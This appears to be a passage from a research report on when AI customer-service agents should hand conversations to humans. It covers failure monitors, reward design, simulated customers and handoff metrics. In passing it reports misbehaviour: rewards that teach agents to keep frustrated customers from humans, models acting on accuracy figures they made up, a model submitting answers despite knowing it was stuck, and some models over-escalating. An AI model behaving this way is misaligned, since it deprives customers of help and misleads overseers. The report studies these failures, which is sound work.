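Suppose three turns have risk scores of 0.2, 0.9 and 0.3 and weights of 0.1, 0.8 and 0.1. The prediction is 0.02 + 0.72 + 0.03 = 0.77. If the chat failed, training adjusts the scores and weights to move this number closer to 1. Over thousands of chats, the model learns to give more weight to the kinds of turns that distinguish failures from successes, even though nobody has labeled those turns.

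### Accuracy against earliness

A monitor also needs a rule for when to raise an alert. The simplest is a threshold on the estimated chance of failure. Baidya and colleagues also trained a stopping policy with an adjustable setting, α, that minimizes

cost = α × (1 if the prediction is wrong, otherwise 0) + (1 − α) × t/T

Here t is the number of turns before the decision, and T is a length that nine out of ten conversations don't exceed. With α at 0.8, the penalty is 0.8 for a wrong prediction and 0.1 for waiting until t is half of T. That wait is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of an error by more than 12.5 percentage points. The policy first learned to imitate a threshold rule and then improved by trial and error. An operator can change α without retraining the policy.

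With a simple threshold, the monitor's best accuracy on the support chats was 81 percent, compared with 70 percent for the running forecast alone. The stopping policy raised the best accuracy to 87 percent. About half of these chats had failed, so guessing would have been right about half the time.

The researchers also asked large language models to estimate the chance of failure after every turn. The best, Gemini 3 Pro, matched that 87 percent but balanced accuracy and earliness slightly less well. Each check with another model, GPT-5.2, cost about two cents, compared with less than a thousandth of a cent for the small monitor. These language models are about a year old, so newer ones may predict failure better.

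These figures are each method's best accuracy regardless of how late its alerts came, so a method can score well by waiting. A version that used only the evidence from individual turns reached 89 percent on the support chats, higher than the full system, but its evidence built up much later.

### When the evidence comes after the best moment

The best time to hand off may be before the evidence for it is clear. If recoverability drops sharply early on, as in the earlier example, a correct prediction of failure can still come too late to help much.

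The stopping policy doesn't solve this problem, because it penalizes every turn of delay equally. Losing the customer's goodwill in message 20 might do far more harm than ten slow messages before it. Baidya and colleagues also didn't test what happened after an alert, so the results don't show how many of the failed chats a human could have saved.

An agent may get earlier warning by checking its own answers than by watching the customer's mood. In the refund chat, comparing the question with the answer would have revealed the error before the customer protested. The AT&T rules similarly relied mainly on signs that the system had misheard or misunderstood the caller.

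Some failures give little early warning. A booking agent may handle every step correctly and then find that no suitable appointment is left. An early handoff in such cases would often be unnecessary, because most conversations that begin the same way turn out fine.

### Frustration in text

People can be frustrated without using angry words. In *Stupid robot, I want to speak to a human!* (Hernandez Caralt, Sekulić and colleagues, 2024), three experts at Telepathy Labs labeled 555 conversations from the company's automated booking and reception system for frustration. The company had been searching messages for insults, profanity and other negative words. This search raised no false alarms, but it caught only 1 percent of the frustrated conversations.

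GPT-4o detected 96 percent of cases of frustration when it had the whole conversation and a description of what frustration looks like. About a quarter of its alerts were false. A standard sentiment tool that read only the last message detected 58 percent, and about half of its alerts were false.

Frustrated customers tended to repeat themselves. In one conversation, a customer could come only after 6 p.m. because of work, but the system missed this and offered its next available slot. The customer said nothing openly negative, so the sign of a breakdown was that the system had ignored the request.

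Repetition can mislead a detector too. Someone who turns down five appointment times may just have a full calendar, and all the methods produced false alarms in long negotiations of this kind. The language models also did poorly in conversations of up to three turns, where they had little context. This matters for early handoffs, which have to be decided after only a few turns. The researchers tested whole conversations and didn't measure how soon the models could have detected the frustration.

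### Frustration in the voice

A phone agent could in principle detect annoyance from a caller's voice before the caller says so. Luo, Lu and Salam (2026), in *Voice-Native LLMs Hear Frustration but Do Not Listen to It*, tested eight models that process audio directly. They turned 353 questions and tasks into speech, with neutral or frustrated wording and a neutral or mildly frustrated voice.

The researchers told the models to ignore the words and judge only the tone. When the wording was neutral, each model recognized the frustrated voice as frustrated in at most 3.1 percent of clips. Seven of the eight recognized strong anger performed by actors in at least 73 percent of clips, so they could detect obvious emotion in a voice. When the wording was frustrated but the voice was neutral, the models reported frustration in 40 to 75 percent of clips.

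Ten human listeners judged shorter excerpts and were right 65 percent of the time. They heard frustration in 56 percent of the frustrated excerpts but also in 25 percent of the neutral ones, so people also have trouble hearing mild annoyance.

The models seem to pick up some of the difference. Luo and colleagues used the internal states of two open models to tell the two voices apart, and succeeded in about two thirds of paired comparisons, where chance would give half. The signal weakened by the time the models answered. Better training might therefore help, but the study used computer-generated English speech, and real callers may sound different.

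### Friction in half of all conversations

An agent that handed off at the first sign of any difficulty would send far too many conversations to humans. In *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026) found friction in 49.7 percent of 249,834 conversations with Anthropic's Claude chatbot from April and May 2026. They defined friction as anything that slowed or blocked the user's progress, including vague requests and rounds of clarification.

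Friction often led somewhere useful, such as a clearer request or a better understanding of the problem. In 78.7 percent of the conversations with friction, users actively tried to get past it. What they did next says more about the likely outcome than the friction itself:

- When users corrected a factual error by the AI, 77 percent of conversations ended productively.
- When they challenged its reasoning, 82 percent did.
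- When they reworded a request without changing it, 20 percent ended unproductively.
- When they reworded a request after removing an image, 40 percent ended unproductively.

An objection from the customer can be a good sign, because it gives the agent information it can use. It is more worrying when the customer rewords the same request, which fits the repetition in the booking conversations.

This evidence is limited because an AI system labeled the conversations and the researchers saw only summaries of groups of them. They also couldn't tell when someone had left the chat and started again elsewhere. People who use Claude for writing or programming may tolerate more friction than customers waiting for a refund.

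### Tension that subsides

Research on online arguments can be used to study trouble that goes away by itself. In conversation derailment forecasting, a model reads a discussion one comment at a time and predicts whether it will end in a personal attack. *Conversations Gone Awry, But Then?* (Tran, Gangavarapu and colleagues, 2025) compared 13 models on discussions from Reddit's ChangeMyView forum. The best model was right 71 percent of the time and raised false alarms in 34 percent of the discussions that stayed civil. Its correct alerts came an average of about four comments before the attack.

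Most evaluations stop at the first alert, but a good forecaster should change its prediction when people calm down. Tran and colleagues therefore added a measure called forecast recovery:

recovery = (correctly withdrawn alerts − wrongly withdrawn alerts) / all conversations

The most accurate model scored 1.8 percent on this measure, and another with almost the same accuracy scored 2.9 percent. The oldest and least accurate model scored highest, at 4.9 percent, but it had raised false alarms in 56 percent of civil discussions and so had many more alerts to withdraw. The measure is therefore useful only alongside the false-alarm rate. An agent also can't withdraw an alert once someone has acted on it, because after a worker takes over, the customer has already gone through the handoff.

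*Wait! There's a Way Out* (Kim, Nguyen and Danescu-Niculescu-Mizil, 2026) compared the best of these models with nine volunteers, who read discussions one comment at a time and decided when to raise an alert. The volunteers' false-alarm rate was 16 percent in their second round, compared with 36 percent for the model on the same sample, but the volunteers missed more of the attacks.

On average, the model's estimate of the risk was lower when the volunteers raised alerts than when the model did, so the volunteers weren't simply waiting for more tension. They seemed better at sensing when a tense moment would pass. The estimated risk fell immediately after 61 percent of the model's alerts but only 24 percent of the volunteers'.

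Kim and colleagues built a system that can similarly hold off on raising an alarm. When the risk crosses the threshold, the system generates ten possible next replies and recalculates the risk after each. If at least eight bring it back below the threshold, the system waits for the real reply. This reduced false alarms from 34.3 to 26.7 percent with the same overall accuracy, but the share of attacks caught also fell, from 76.1 to 68.4 percent. Raising the threshold instead would have done almost as well, catching 66.8 percent of attacks with the same rate of false alarms.

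A forum moderator loses little by waiting for one more comment, but a customer service agent that waits may miss the chance for repair if recoverability is about to drop. Unlike a moderator, the agent writes half of the conversation, so it could simulate how the customer would respond to each reply it is considering and hand off if none seemed likely to help.

### False alarms when failures are rare

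The share of alerts that are correct depends heavily on how often conversations fail. The AT&T rules flagged about 50 percent of problematic calls and 6 percent of successful ones. Suppose a better system made failures much rarer, while the rules kept the same detection and false-alarm rates:

| Per 1,000 calls | One third fail, as in the AT&T test | One in 20 fails |
|---|---|---|
| Failing calls | 329 | 50 |
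| Failing calls flagged | 164 | 25 |
| Successful calls flagged | 39 | 55 |
| Share of alerts that are correct | 81% | 31% |

An equally good detector can give mostly false alarms where failures are rarer. About 50 percent of the support chats that Baidya and colleagues used failed, and half of the Reddit discussions ended in an attack. A company whose agent fails less often would get a larger share of false alarms from the same monitors.

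Frequent checking increases the chance of a false alarm during a conversation. If a monitor had a 1 percent chance of a false alarm after each message, and the checks were independent, it would raise at least one in about 18 percent of 20-message conversations. Real checks aren't independent, because a harmless phrase may stay in the history and affect later checks. An operator should still measure false alarms per conversation rather than per message.

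Like the nurses at Kaiser, a customer service supervisor could glance at a flagged conversation before deciding whether to hand it off. If each glance takes 15 seconds, checking the 80 alerts in the second column would take only 20 minutes and would find 25 failing conversations. Handing off all 80 immediately would take far more time and would interrupt 55 conversations that were going well.

### Languages and ways of showing distress

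There is little evidence on whether these signals work equally well for everyone. Ghassel and colleagues report that their breakdown detector, trained on English and Japanese conversations, worked well in both languages. But a contradiction is probably easier to recognize across languages than irritation is. The derailment studies used only English discussions from a few online communities, and Kim and colleagues warn that their models may have learned those communities' ideas of what counts as hostile.

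Personal style could cause similar errors. A detector may flag a contented customer who writes bluntly and miss one who gives up politely. Messages in the booking conversations averaged only about three words, which gave a detector little text to judge from. Even the experts who labeled those conversations agreed only moderately, scoring 0.48 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement.

An overall accuracy figure can hide such differences. A company could check for them by measuring missed failures and false alarms separately for each language, and by following up on a random sample of chats that raised no alert. It should judge failure by whether the problem was solved, because labels based on angry wording would leave out the same quiet customers the monitor misses.

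## How can an agent be trained to hand off in time?

A forecast of trouble helps only if the agent acts on it, and language models differ widely in how readily they pass a decision to a person. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju compared eight models from four families on decisions with known outcomes, such as whether a lender had approved a loan or a hotel guest had canceled a booking. Each model made a prediction, was shown that prediction, and then chose whether to act on it or escalate.

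The researchers also told the models how accurate a simple rule was in similar cases, for example 91 percent for loan applicants with a high credit score. All eight models escalated less as this figure rose, but at very different rates. For each model, the researchers fitted a straight line to the escalation rates and found the accuracy at which the line crossed 50 percent.

This threshold was 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for the smaller GPT-5-nano. In the Qwen family, the smaller model had the lower threshold, 56 percent compared with 81 percent for the larger one. The threshold was above 100 percent for Llama 3.3 70B and Mixtral 8x7B, so according to the fitted line, they would escalate more than half the time even when the prediction was certain to be right.

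Confidence didn't explain the differences either. When no accuracy was stated, Mixtral 8x7B escalated as rarely as if its expected accuracy were 97 percent, yet it had one of the two highest thresholds. A company therefore has to measure how its own model behaves, and measure again when it changes models.

### Teaching a model what mistakes cost

DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju then tried to correct this behavior. They assumed a wrong action was four times as bad as an escalation, so the right rule was to escalate whenever the stated accuracy was below 75 percent. The table shows how often two of the models made the right choice.

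| | Qwen3.5-9B | GPT-5-mini |
|---|---|---|
| No extra help | 62.0% | 64.7% |
| Told the relative costs | 63.9% | 75.8% |
| More reasoning before answering | 61.9% | 73.2% |
| Both | 78.8% | 87.1% |

Neither giving the Qwen model the costs nor having it reason more did much alone. More reasoning improved its predictions but also made it escalate less. The model needed the costs as a reason to escalate and the extra reasoning to work out what they implied.

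Fine-tuning, which means further training on chosen examples, worked better still. The examples spelled out the calculation: read the stated accuracy, work out the error rate, multiply it by the cost of an error, and compare the result with the cost of escalating. The Qwen model then chose correctly almost every time, including on movie recommendations, which weren't in the fine-tuning examples.

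But when the researchers removed the stated accuracy, the share of right choices fell to about 84 percent. The model still did the arithmetic correctly, but with an accuracy it had made up, usually between 75 and 85 percent. When an error cost four times as much as an escalation, only 48 to 68 percent of its choices were right. The threshold for acting was then 75 percent, and the made-up figures were rarely lower, so the model would nearly always act.

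A customer service agent is in this harder position, because nobody tells it how likely its next reply is to work. It also has to decide when to escalate, whereas each case in these tests was a single decision with known, fixed costs. The model could not try once and escalate later, and customers did not become harder to help over time.

### Labels from people

The most direct way to teach timing is to have people read old conversations and mark the turn where the agent should have handed off. Some companies already have similar labels. On Taobao, each human-initiated escalation marked a moment when a worker thought the chat needed a person. But workers stepped in only when they happened to be looking, so a chat without an intervention may still have needed one.

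People also disagree about the right turn, as the clinicians who labeled crisis conversations for DistressBench did.

Labels that workers produce on the job are noisy too. *Learning Selective LLM Autonomy from Copilot Feedback in Enterprise Customer Support Workflows* (Borovkov, Rykov and colleagues, 2026) describes a system at the company T-Tech that suggests the next step to a support operator, who accepts or corrects it. The researchers analyzed 9,370 rejected suggestions and estimated that 37.2 percent of the rejections were due to the operator's preferences or to optional steps. A model trained to treat every rejected suggestion as an error would hand off too often.

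An operator may also have information that the agent lacks. Stoianov, Tsymboi and colleagues (2026), in *Learning from Unreliable Operator References*, checked 8,680 factual claims in T-Tech operators' replies against the documents and customer records available to the company's AI agent. Those sources fully supported only 74.8 percent of the claims. So an operator might continue alone where the agent should hand off.

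Automated judges can label conversations more cheaply. One check in *SCOPE* (2026) uses a language model to label whether a conversation warranted escalation and whether the agent's last reply escalated it. The agent passes if the two labels match. But a handoff in round 9 could pass even if the customer had needed a human since round 3.

### Learning from how conversations ended

The monitor in the previous section learned to predict failure from final outcomes alone. Learning when to hand off is harder, because a log contains only what followed the choice the agent or worker made. If a worker took over in round 7 and the customer came back the next day, nobody knows whether a takeover in round 4 would have prevented the customer's return.

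A model could also wrongly learn to keep frustrated customers away from humans. In Wang and colleagues' data, emotional escalations raised the retrial rate, but chats that the AI finished alone did not. A model trained only to pick the choice with better outcomes might therefore avoid escalating, even though the comparison is between frustrated customers and calmer ones.

A run can appear to succeed by accident. The grading instructions in *MemComposer* (2026) label a run a "fake pass" if it met its target only because, for example, the agent transferred the customer instead of solving the problem or the customer gave up.

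This could happen in Borovkov and colleagues' system. If a customer didn't reply to the system within a time limit, the session counted as automated, and any later message started a new session. A customer who gave up would therefore have counted as a success. However, operators rated the solutions separately, and their ratings showed no significant drop in quality.

### What different rewards teach

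In reinforcement learning, an agent tries many responses, receives a score for each, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. Nobody has to label the turn at which the agent should hand off, but a badly chosen scoring rule can train it to hand off too early or too late.

Suppose an agent can either hand off now or try once more. If the attempt fails, 30 percent of customers leave, and the rest go to a human, who solves 90 percent of cases. The table compares three invented rewards when the attempt has a 20 or 70 percent chance of success.

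| Reward | Hand off now | Try again (20% chance) | Try again (70% chance) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Containment: 1 if no human joins | 0 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| Missed handoffs: −1 for every failed attempt | 0 | −0.80 | −0.30 |
| Result: 10 for a solved case, −2 for using a human | 7.0 | 5.9 | 8.5 |

Under the containment reward, trying again always has a higher expected reward than handing off. With a 20 percent chance of success, more than half of the expected reward comes from customers who give up (0.24 of 0.44). Even an agent with no chance of solving the problem would earn 0.3 by continuing and nothing by handing off.

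Punishing every missed handoff has the opposite effect. An agent with a 99 percent chance of success would still expect to lose 0.01 by trying, so it would learn to transfer everyone immediately. Only the third reward favors a handoff when the chance of success is 20 percent and another try when it is 70 percent. But to use it, a company must know whether cases were really solved, including the cases of customers who left.

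T-Tech's AI agent answers questions about a bank's referral program. Stoianov and colleagues wanted to raise its containment, the share of conversations closed without a human, while keeping serious errors below 5 percent. In training, they scored the agent mainly on whether its replies were accurate and complete. A handoff earned nothing unless the customer had asked for an operator or the request didn't require looking anything up. So the agent would normally have scored zero if it checked the customer's record, found that only an operator could fix the problem, and handed off.

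Even so, the agent did well in a randomized test with about 17,500 conversations in each group:

| | Older scripted bot | New agent |
|---|---|---|
| Closed without a human | 63.3% | 80.8% |
| Repeat contact within 48 hours | 34.1% | 28.9% |
| Average satisfaction (difference not significant) | 4.45 | 4.38 |

The drop in repeat contact suggests that the agent's higher containment rate didn't come just from wearing customers down. Rewarding good answers probably prevented much of the harm described in the invented example. But the test compared the agent with a scripted bot, not with a version that handed off earlier, so it can't show whether the agent handed off at the right time.

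One warning sign came from saved conversations that the old bot had failed to handle, where the agent's response suited the customer's need in 71.5 percent of cases, compared with 80.4 percent for a version trained to imitate a stronger model. Ignoring a request for a human or failing to acknowledge annoyance counted as an error. The researchers also trained the agent on single replies, so its training score never reflected how a reply affected the rest of the conversation.

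### Rewards for asking at the right point

Other researchers have trained agents to ask for help partway through a task. In *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) took 300 programming and database tasks and, in each one, removed three to five essential pieces of information or made them ambiguous or contradictory. Most of these gaps became apparent only after the agent had started work. The agent could then ask a simulated human, who answered only questions about a real gap.

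Claude Opus 4.6 solved 90.7 percent of the database tasks within three attempts when it had all the information, but 39.3 percent when it had to decide for itself what to ask. GPT-5.3-Codex fell from 86.0 to 5.3 percent. Newer models may do better, but the size of these drops shows that being able to do a task and recognizing when to ask for help are different skills.

Trinh and colleagues then trained a smaller model, Qwen3 32B, with reinforcement learning. It received a reward of 0.3 for each useful question and a penalty of 0.1 for each irrelevant or repeated one, plus a final reward for the share of gaps it had found. After training, the model asked better questions and solved more tasks. Training on database tasks also improved its performance on programming tasks, and vice versa, so it seems to have learned something general about recognizing what it didn't know.

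With these numbers, a question is worth asking if it has more than a 25 percent chance of being useful, even before counting the final reward. That threshold suits a colleague who answers instantly and never tires of questions, but it would be too low for a handoff, which takes much more of a person's time. *PACT* (2026), a study of robots that assist people, describes a training method with separate penalties for interrupting the person and for acting wrongly without asking, so a company could set each to suit its situation.

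Neither reward includes a penalty for asking late. A useful question earned the same 0.3 whether it came early or late, although a customer might have lost patience before a late one.

### A price on delay

A company could subtract a fixed penalty from the agent's reward for every turn before a handoff. If the penalty is too small, the agent will keep conversations too long, and if it is too large, the agent will hand off cases it could have solved. A fixed penalty also treats every turn of delay as equally harmful, as the stopping policy in the previous section did.

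There is no obvious way to choose the size of the penalty. *Optimising Call Centre Operations using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) trained a system to route callers to staff, with a penalty of 125 for events such as a caller hanging up. The researchers based this on the average wait of about 126 seconds in simulations with random routing. That gives the penalty a sensible scale, but it doesn't measure how bad it is to lose a caller.

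Scoring individual turns can also make an agent worse. Modecrua, Kaewtawee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Turn Reinforcement Learning for Tool-Calling Agents with Iterative Reward Calibration*, trained agents on simulated airline customers. An agent rewarded only for the final result passed 68 percent of its tests, while a version that also earned points for individual steps passed 54 percent. For example, the second agent got 0.3 points for looking up information, although lookups were equally common in successful and failed conversations.

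The researchers attribute about 70 percent of this gap to a different learning rate, the setting that controls how much each training step changes the model. The step-by-step rewards may therefore have lowered the pass rate by only about four points. When they based the rewards on which steps distinguished success from failure, the pass rate rose to 69.5 percent. The same approach could help set the penalty for delaying a handoff, but only with data on the outcomes of handoffs made at different times.

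A falling handoff rate during training is also hard to interpret. In *Adaptive Collaboration with Humans* (2026), a group of AI agents learned when to pass mathematics and general knowledge questions to a human, and passed on fewer as training continued. The researchers took this as a sign that the agents were solving more themselves. In customer conversations, a falling rate could also mean that an agent had learned to wait too long before handing off.

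### Simulated customers

Reinforcement learning needs thousands of practice conversations, and few companies would let an untrained agent practice on real customers. Researchers therefore use language models to play the customers. With simulated customers, they can also replay the same conversation with a handoff at round 3, 5 or 7.

Simulated customers may be too patient. In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play airline and retail customers in 165 tasks and compared them with 31 simulators. The simulated customers were more cooperative, gave more of their information at the start, and tended to change course quietly when the agent made a mistake, whereas people were more likely to push back. Agents succeeded more often with simulated customers than with people.

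The best simulator scored 76.0 on an overall scale of similarity to human behavior and judgments, while different groups of people scored 92.7 when compared with one another. Simulators were better at imitating people's reactions to errors, which matter most for timing a handoff. The best simulator score for these reactions was 88.1, compared with 93.5 for people.

But these people were also playing a role. None of them had lost a real flight or was waiting for their own money, so even a simulator that matched them perfectly might be calmer than a real customer. An agent trained with such a simulator could learn that a fourth attempt does no harm. A company could make its simulated customers less patient, but it would need records of real customers to know how much less.

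### NatWest's agent for customers in distress

Some companies rely on instructions instead of training. *Helping Customers in Distress* (Atreya, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) describes an agent at the British bank NatWest that questions customers who report fraud, scams or disputed payments, then classifies each case so that it reaches the right team. The bank used existing language models with detailed written instructions.

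A separate agent watches for reasons to end the automated chat, including signs that the customer is vulnerable or wants to stop. When it finds one, it guides the customer to another route, such as a direct phone line to a specialist team. If the customer has to make the call, this is closer to a referral than a handoff.

In tests, more than 90 percent of the handoffs this agent triggered were correct, and it caught more than 90 percent of the cases that needed one. But the tests used a set of trigger phrases, so they don't show whether the agent would notice a distressed customer who used none of them, or how many turns that would take.

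The bank's experts and an AI judge also gave conversations yes-or-no ratings. They agreed in 79 to 92 percent of cases on matters such as factual accuracy, but in only about 60 percent on empathy and frustration, where random guessing would produce 50 percent agreement. An AI judge like this would be a poor source of training labels for emotional escalations.

### Fixed rules with a model's proposal

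In another design, the language model can propose a handoff but can't decide on it. *Evidence-in-the-Loop* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a customer service system in which ordinary program code tracks clarifying questions and requests for a human. The code limits how many questions the model can ask and determines whether the conversation qualifies for a handoff, which requires more than a single keyword.

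Rules like these are easy to inspect and change, and a model that has learned to avoid handoffs can't override them. But they can be too rigid. Wu and colleagues' system clears what it has accumulated when the customer changes the subject, so one problem doesn't affect the next. A customer who gives up on one question and moves to another might then have to go through a new series of failed attempts before being handed off.

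Reviewers judged the new system correct in 89.5 percent of sampled production sessions, compared with 79.0 percent for its predecessor. This improvement is only weak evidence that the new system hands off at the right time, because the researchers had not fully labeled whether it chose the right action, and they describe its handoff limits as settings, not as tested values.

### A separate monitor or the agent's own judgment?

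An agent can often detect before any outside monitor that it lacks the means to help, because its search has found nothing or it has no tool for the request. Its judgment is therefore useful for technical escalations, but less reliable after a misunderstanding, since an agent that has misread the question has no obvious sign that it needs help.

Agents also don't always act on their doubts. In 45 percent of one class of Claude Opus 4.6's failures in Trinh and colleagues' tests, the model recognized in its written reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway. A monitor that read this reasoning could have called for a human.

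Borovkov and colleagues compared the two approaches more directly. They trained a separate model on operators' reactions to predict whether an operator would accept each important step. This worked modestly better than relying on the first model's own confidence, raising precision by 3.84 points. With this check, the system completed 45 percent of sessions without an operator and cut operators' working time per customer by 39 percent compared with human-only service. However, operators could correct a single step and return control to the AI, which is easier than rescuing a conversation that has gone wrong.

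With a separate monitor, a company can change the handoff threshold without retraining the agent. Training the monitor on solved problems instead of containment also avoids rewarding it for keeping customers away from humans. But the monitor may detect frustration too late, as Alibaba's seems to have done, and one built on the same model as the agent may misread the customer in the same way.

Using both makes sense, with the agent reporting what it can't do, the monitor checking for misunderstanding and frustration, and a fixed rule handing off customers who ask for a human. But false alarms from the agent and the monitor add up. If each wrongly flagged 5 percent of good conversations, independently of the other, together they would interrupt nearly 10 percent, so each would need a stricter threshold than it would alone.

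## How can one tell whether a handoff came at the right moment?

A stricter threshold prevents some false alarms but delays some handoffs, so a company also needs to check whether handoffs come at the right moment. Most companies can't tell this from the figures they already collect.

### Escalation and containment rates

Suppose two agents each handle 100 conversations, of which 30 need a human. The first agent hands off those 30 in round 3. The second hands off only 15 of them, in round 9, as well as 15 customers it could have helped itself. Both have an escalation rate of 30 percent and a containment rate of 70 percent.

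A company can learn more by reading a sample of old conversations, marking those that needed a human, and comparing them with the ones the agent handed over. Qiscus' *AI Escalation Management*, a guide from a seller of customer service software, recommends this and also treats a very short conversation with the human as a sign that the handoff was unnecessary. That sign is less reliable, because a worker may finish quickly by approving a refund that the AI had no authority to give.

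### Marking the turn

*Time to Transfer* (Liu, Gao and colleagues, 2020) used 7,500 Taobao chats about clothing and makeup. Five experts labeled every turn as either "normal" or "transferable", meaning the chat should go to a human. They marked a turn as transferable if the customer asked for a human, showed negative emotion or received an unsatisfactory answer. They could also mark turns in which the customer or the chatbot repeated itself. They labeled about 19 percent of turns as transferable, and 93 percent of chats contained at least one such turn.

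Standard accuracy measures treat an alert one turn away from a marked turn as completely wrong. The researchers therefore devised a score called Golden Transfer within Tolerance, which gives partial credit for near misses. For each alert,

credit = exp(−d² / (2 × T² × w))

Here d is the number of turns between the alert and a marked turn, and T is the tolerance, which Liu and colleagues set at 1, 2 or 3. The weight w is 1 + λ for an early alert and 1 − λ for a late one, where λ is between −1 and 1. A positive λ penalizes late alerts more than early ones, and a negative λ does the reverse.

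If a chat has several marked turns, each alert gets the highest credit that any marked turn would give it. The chat's score is the average credit of its alerts. A chat with no marks and no alerts scores 1, and a chat with only marks or only alerts scores 0.

When λ is 0, w is 1, and an alert one turn early scores exp(−1/2), or 0.61, at a tolerance of 1. Wider tolerances raise this score to 0.88 and 0.95. When λ is 0.5 and the tolerance is 1, an alert scores 0.72 if it comes one turn early and 0.37 if it comes one turn late.

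These settings can change the results a lot. On the clothing chats, the researchers' own model scored 73 percent with a tolerance of 1 and 86 percent with a tolerance of 3, which is generous because the average chat had only about ten turns. Two rival models also swapped places in the ranking when the researchers changed λ. A company therefore has to decide how bad a delay is before using the score to choose an agent.

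### A perfect score for a late alert

One test chat shows a problem with the formula. A customer asked how a "buy two get one free" offer worked, and the chatbot kept giving general answers. The experts marked turn 7, a long text about sales rules; turn 9, in which the customer didn't understand how to order; and turn 12, in which the customer asked, "Is any human here?"

The table gives the score for three sets of alerts, with a tolerance of 1 and λ at 0. The first two come from models in the study, and the third is hypothetical.

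| Turns with an alert | Published score | First alert compared with first mark |
|---|---|---|
| 7, 9, 10 and 12 | 0.90 | 1.00 |
| 10 and 12 | 0.80 | 0.01 |
| 12 only | 1.00 | 0.00 |

A model that waited until the customer asked for a human would get a perfect score, because the formula doesn't penalize missed marks as long as the chat has at least one alert. A higher λ wouldn't help, since an alert on a marked turn always earns full credit. Comparing only the first alert with the first mark, as in the last column, would fix this.

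A more basic flaw would remain, because the marks are opinions about when a chat should go to a human and don't show that a human would have repaired more at turn 7 than at turn 12. The experts also labeled each turn without considering whether a handoff there would be early or late.

The people who labeled the Taobao conversations agreed closely, scoring about 0.9 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement among the clinicians who labeled crisis conversations turn by turn was barely better than chance. The Taobao labels were probably easier to apply because they had explicit criteria, such as a request for a human. But people can agree on a label and still be wrong about the best moment to step in.

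### Later sets of labeled chats

Liu, Song and colleagues (2021), in *A Role-Selected Sharing Network for Joint Machine-Human Chatting Handoff*, added the same kind of labels to 13,540 Taobao chats that customers had already rated. In chats with lower ratings, the marked turns tended to come later.

This fits the idea that late handoffs do harm, but there is a simpler explanation. A customer whose problem is still unsolved at the end of a chat will complain then, so the last marks will be late and the rating low. The researchers didn't vary the timing of handoffs, so the pattern can't show what an earlier handoff would have achieved.

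Qiscus has built a labeled set for agents based on large language models. Human annotators judged 85 percent of the messages (3,612 of 4,265) transferable, compared with 19 percent in the first Taobao set. Using two older models, Qiscus tested both a single AI agent that did everything and a group of specialized agents that shared the work.

The single agent flagged only 29 percent of the transferable messages with Gemini 2.5 Flash and 64 percent with GPT-4.1. The group of specialized agents tended to hand off too soon. With Gemini, it correctly left 46 percent of the other messages with the AI, compared with 92 percent for the single agent. So both an agent's design and its model can affect when it hands off.

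The unusual mix of labels makes the overall scores hard to interpret. Qiscus reports macro F1, which averages an agent's performance on the two kinds of message and runs from 0 to 1. The best design scored 0.63, and the single agent with Gemini scored 0.33. An agent that asked for a human at every message would score 0.46. Macro F1 also covers every message, although in a real conversation an agent that hands off correctly at the first marked message has nothing left to do at the later ones.

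### Checking a written rule

A company can avoid some disagreement by writing down when a handoff is due. One test in *SCOPE* uses a rule that requires escalation once a customer has raised the same unresolved request at least three times, in any wording. A message that adds a new question or detail doesn't count. For each of the test's 371 support conversations, a model has to say whether the agent's last reply escalated exactly when the rule required it.

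OpenAI's small GPT-5.4 nano was right 56 percent of the time when it received the whole rule at once. When *SCOPE* split the rule into simple questions and combined the answers with ordinary code, the same model reached 82 percent. The larger GPT-5.5 reached 89 percent without the split. Companies can therefore check such a rule cheaply across many conversations, but the check can't show whether three repetitions is the right limit, since the customer may have lost patience after two.

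### Simulated customers

In *Evaluating LLMs as Agentic Workflow Executors in Real-World Customer Support Skills*, Laskar, Singh and colleagues (2026) built 500 test scenarios from procedures found in about 350,000 real support transcripts. They tested 17 models as the agent, with a language model playing the customer. A conversation could pass if the agent solved the problem or made an appropriate transfer to a human, which is fairer than counting every transfer as a failure.

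But the conversation ends at the transfer, so the test can't show what the human could still repair. A slow agent may lose points for efficiency, but that score doesn't affect whether the conversation passes, so an agent that made the customer wait six turns for an appropriate transfer could still pass.

*Can LLM Agents Resolve Service Failures?* (Ng, Hong and colleagues, 2026) introduces ServiceBench, whose 2,500 scenarios come from public complaints to airlines, hotels, restaurants, shops, and ride and delivery services. The simulated customer starts with a partial account and reveals more depending on how the agent responds. The conversation ends when the customer accepts a solution or gives up.

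Between 1 and 5 percent of customers gave up on GPT-5, depending on the industry, compared with 33 to 48 percent for GPT-4o mini. Weaker agents tended to lose customers sooner. Some agents kept people talking for many turns without getting closer to a solution, so a long conversation doesn't necessarily mean the agent should continue.

In a real service, an agent that pays compensation too early might also close a complaint before anyone discovers that it needs a human. Qwen3-32B made its first offer of compensation in its first reply in 92 percent of the conversations that Ng and colleagues examined. By then, the customer had revealed only about 19 percent of the relevant facts.

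ServiceBench has no human worker to take over, so it doesn't test handoffs. Researchers could add one, played by a person or a stronger model with more authority, and replay each complaint with a takeover at turn 2, 4 or 6. *Handoff Curves (2026)* describes a similar test for AI models that take over from one another in simulated tasks, including retail service. It measures whether the task still succeeds after a handoff at each chosen step.

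This would produce evidence about outcomes without putting customers at risk. But the results would depend on how quickly the simulated customers lost patience, and simulated customers tend to be more cooperative than real ones. People with experience of service work rated the realism of ServiceBench's simulated customers at 4.12 out of 5 on average. That is encouraging, but a conversation can look realistic even if a real customer would have left two turns earlier.

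### AI judges of frustration and empathy

Researchers often use language models to score these tests, because people can't read thousands of conversations. In Laskar and colleagues' test, five AI judges scored the same conversations. They agreed only moderately on which ones passed, averaging 0.52 on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The strictest judge passed GPT-5.4 in 34 percent of conversations, and the most lenient passed it in 59 percent. The researchers had no human scores to show which judge was most accurate.

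Ng and colleagues compared AI judges with three people, who scored 200 conversations from 1 to 5 on how well the agent had treated the customer. The average correlation between two people's scores was 0.81, and GPT-5's scores had a correlation of 0.83 with the three people's combined scores. At NatWest, an AI judge and the bank's experts agreed on empathy and frustration only about 60 percent of the time.

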